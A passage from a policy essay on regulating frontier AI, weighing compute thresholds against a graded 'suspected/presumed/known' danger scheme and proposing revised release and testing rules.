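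Someone would also have to define which work makes models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, acknowledge that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a more complex one, partly so that companies can use the rest of their computing power to improve safety. Companies could then also dispute which of their work the definition covers.

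A precise number may also be a poor measure of danger. In 2025, xAI's policy required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied this figure to any specific threat scenario or safeguard.

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues tended to disagree with a single compute threshold (−0.53). They agreed that compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and moderately supported using them to find systems that need closer scrutiny (0.68). Finding such systems seems the right role for compute thresholds within the scheme. Simple limits also suit a policy of slowing all advanced development, because officials don't need to know what each model can do. But officials can't use them to tell which of two similar-sized models needs filters against biological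 weapons.

The length of disputes over grades would show whether grading is practical. If appeals regularly take longer than the models in question stay in use, the regulator should merge the contested grades. A compute threshold may be failing if a group of models below it performs as well as those above it.

### Which objections should change the scheme

Four rules need changing.

| Rule | First version | Revised version |
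|---|---|---|
| **New version of a "suspected" model** | On sale while the company tests it | The same if it had little extra training; otherwise no public release before the standard tests |
| **"Tested without finding"** | Expires after 12 months or when the developer adds significant new tools | Expires after three months or when the developer adds significant new tools |
| **Choice of tests** | The panel checks the evidence behind the developer's proposed grade | The panel also chooses the tests in advance and sees every result |
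| **Release when harm could reach the scale of a pandemic** | Withheld only if "known" | Withheld if "known", "presumed" or "suspected", until the panel finds that the safeguards prevent material help |

The three-month limit is a judgement about cost as well as the speed of progress, and the regulator could lengthen it if progress slowed. The last change makes sense only if the expected loss is large enough to justify withholding several leading models at once.

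Changing abilities and the developer's control of the evidence would undermine a single capability threshold just as much, so they aren't arguments against grading itself. Slow evidence and severe harm threaten the scheme more, especially together. If trials rarely finish while a model is in use, few models will move between "suspected", "presumed" and "known". If all three grades also carry the same duties because the harm is severe, the panel will spend time and money on distinctions that have no practical effect.

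In that situation, a regulator would do better to set one low threshold, require strong safeguards above it and let developers earn an exemption with good evidence. The same is true if the regulator can't recruit enough experts to grade models before newer versions are released.
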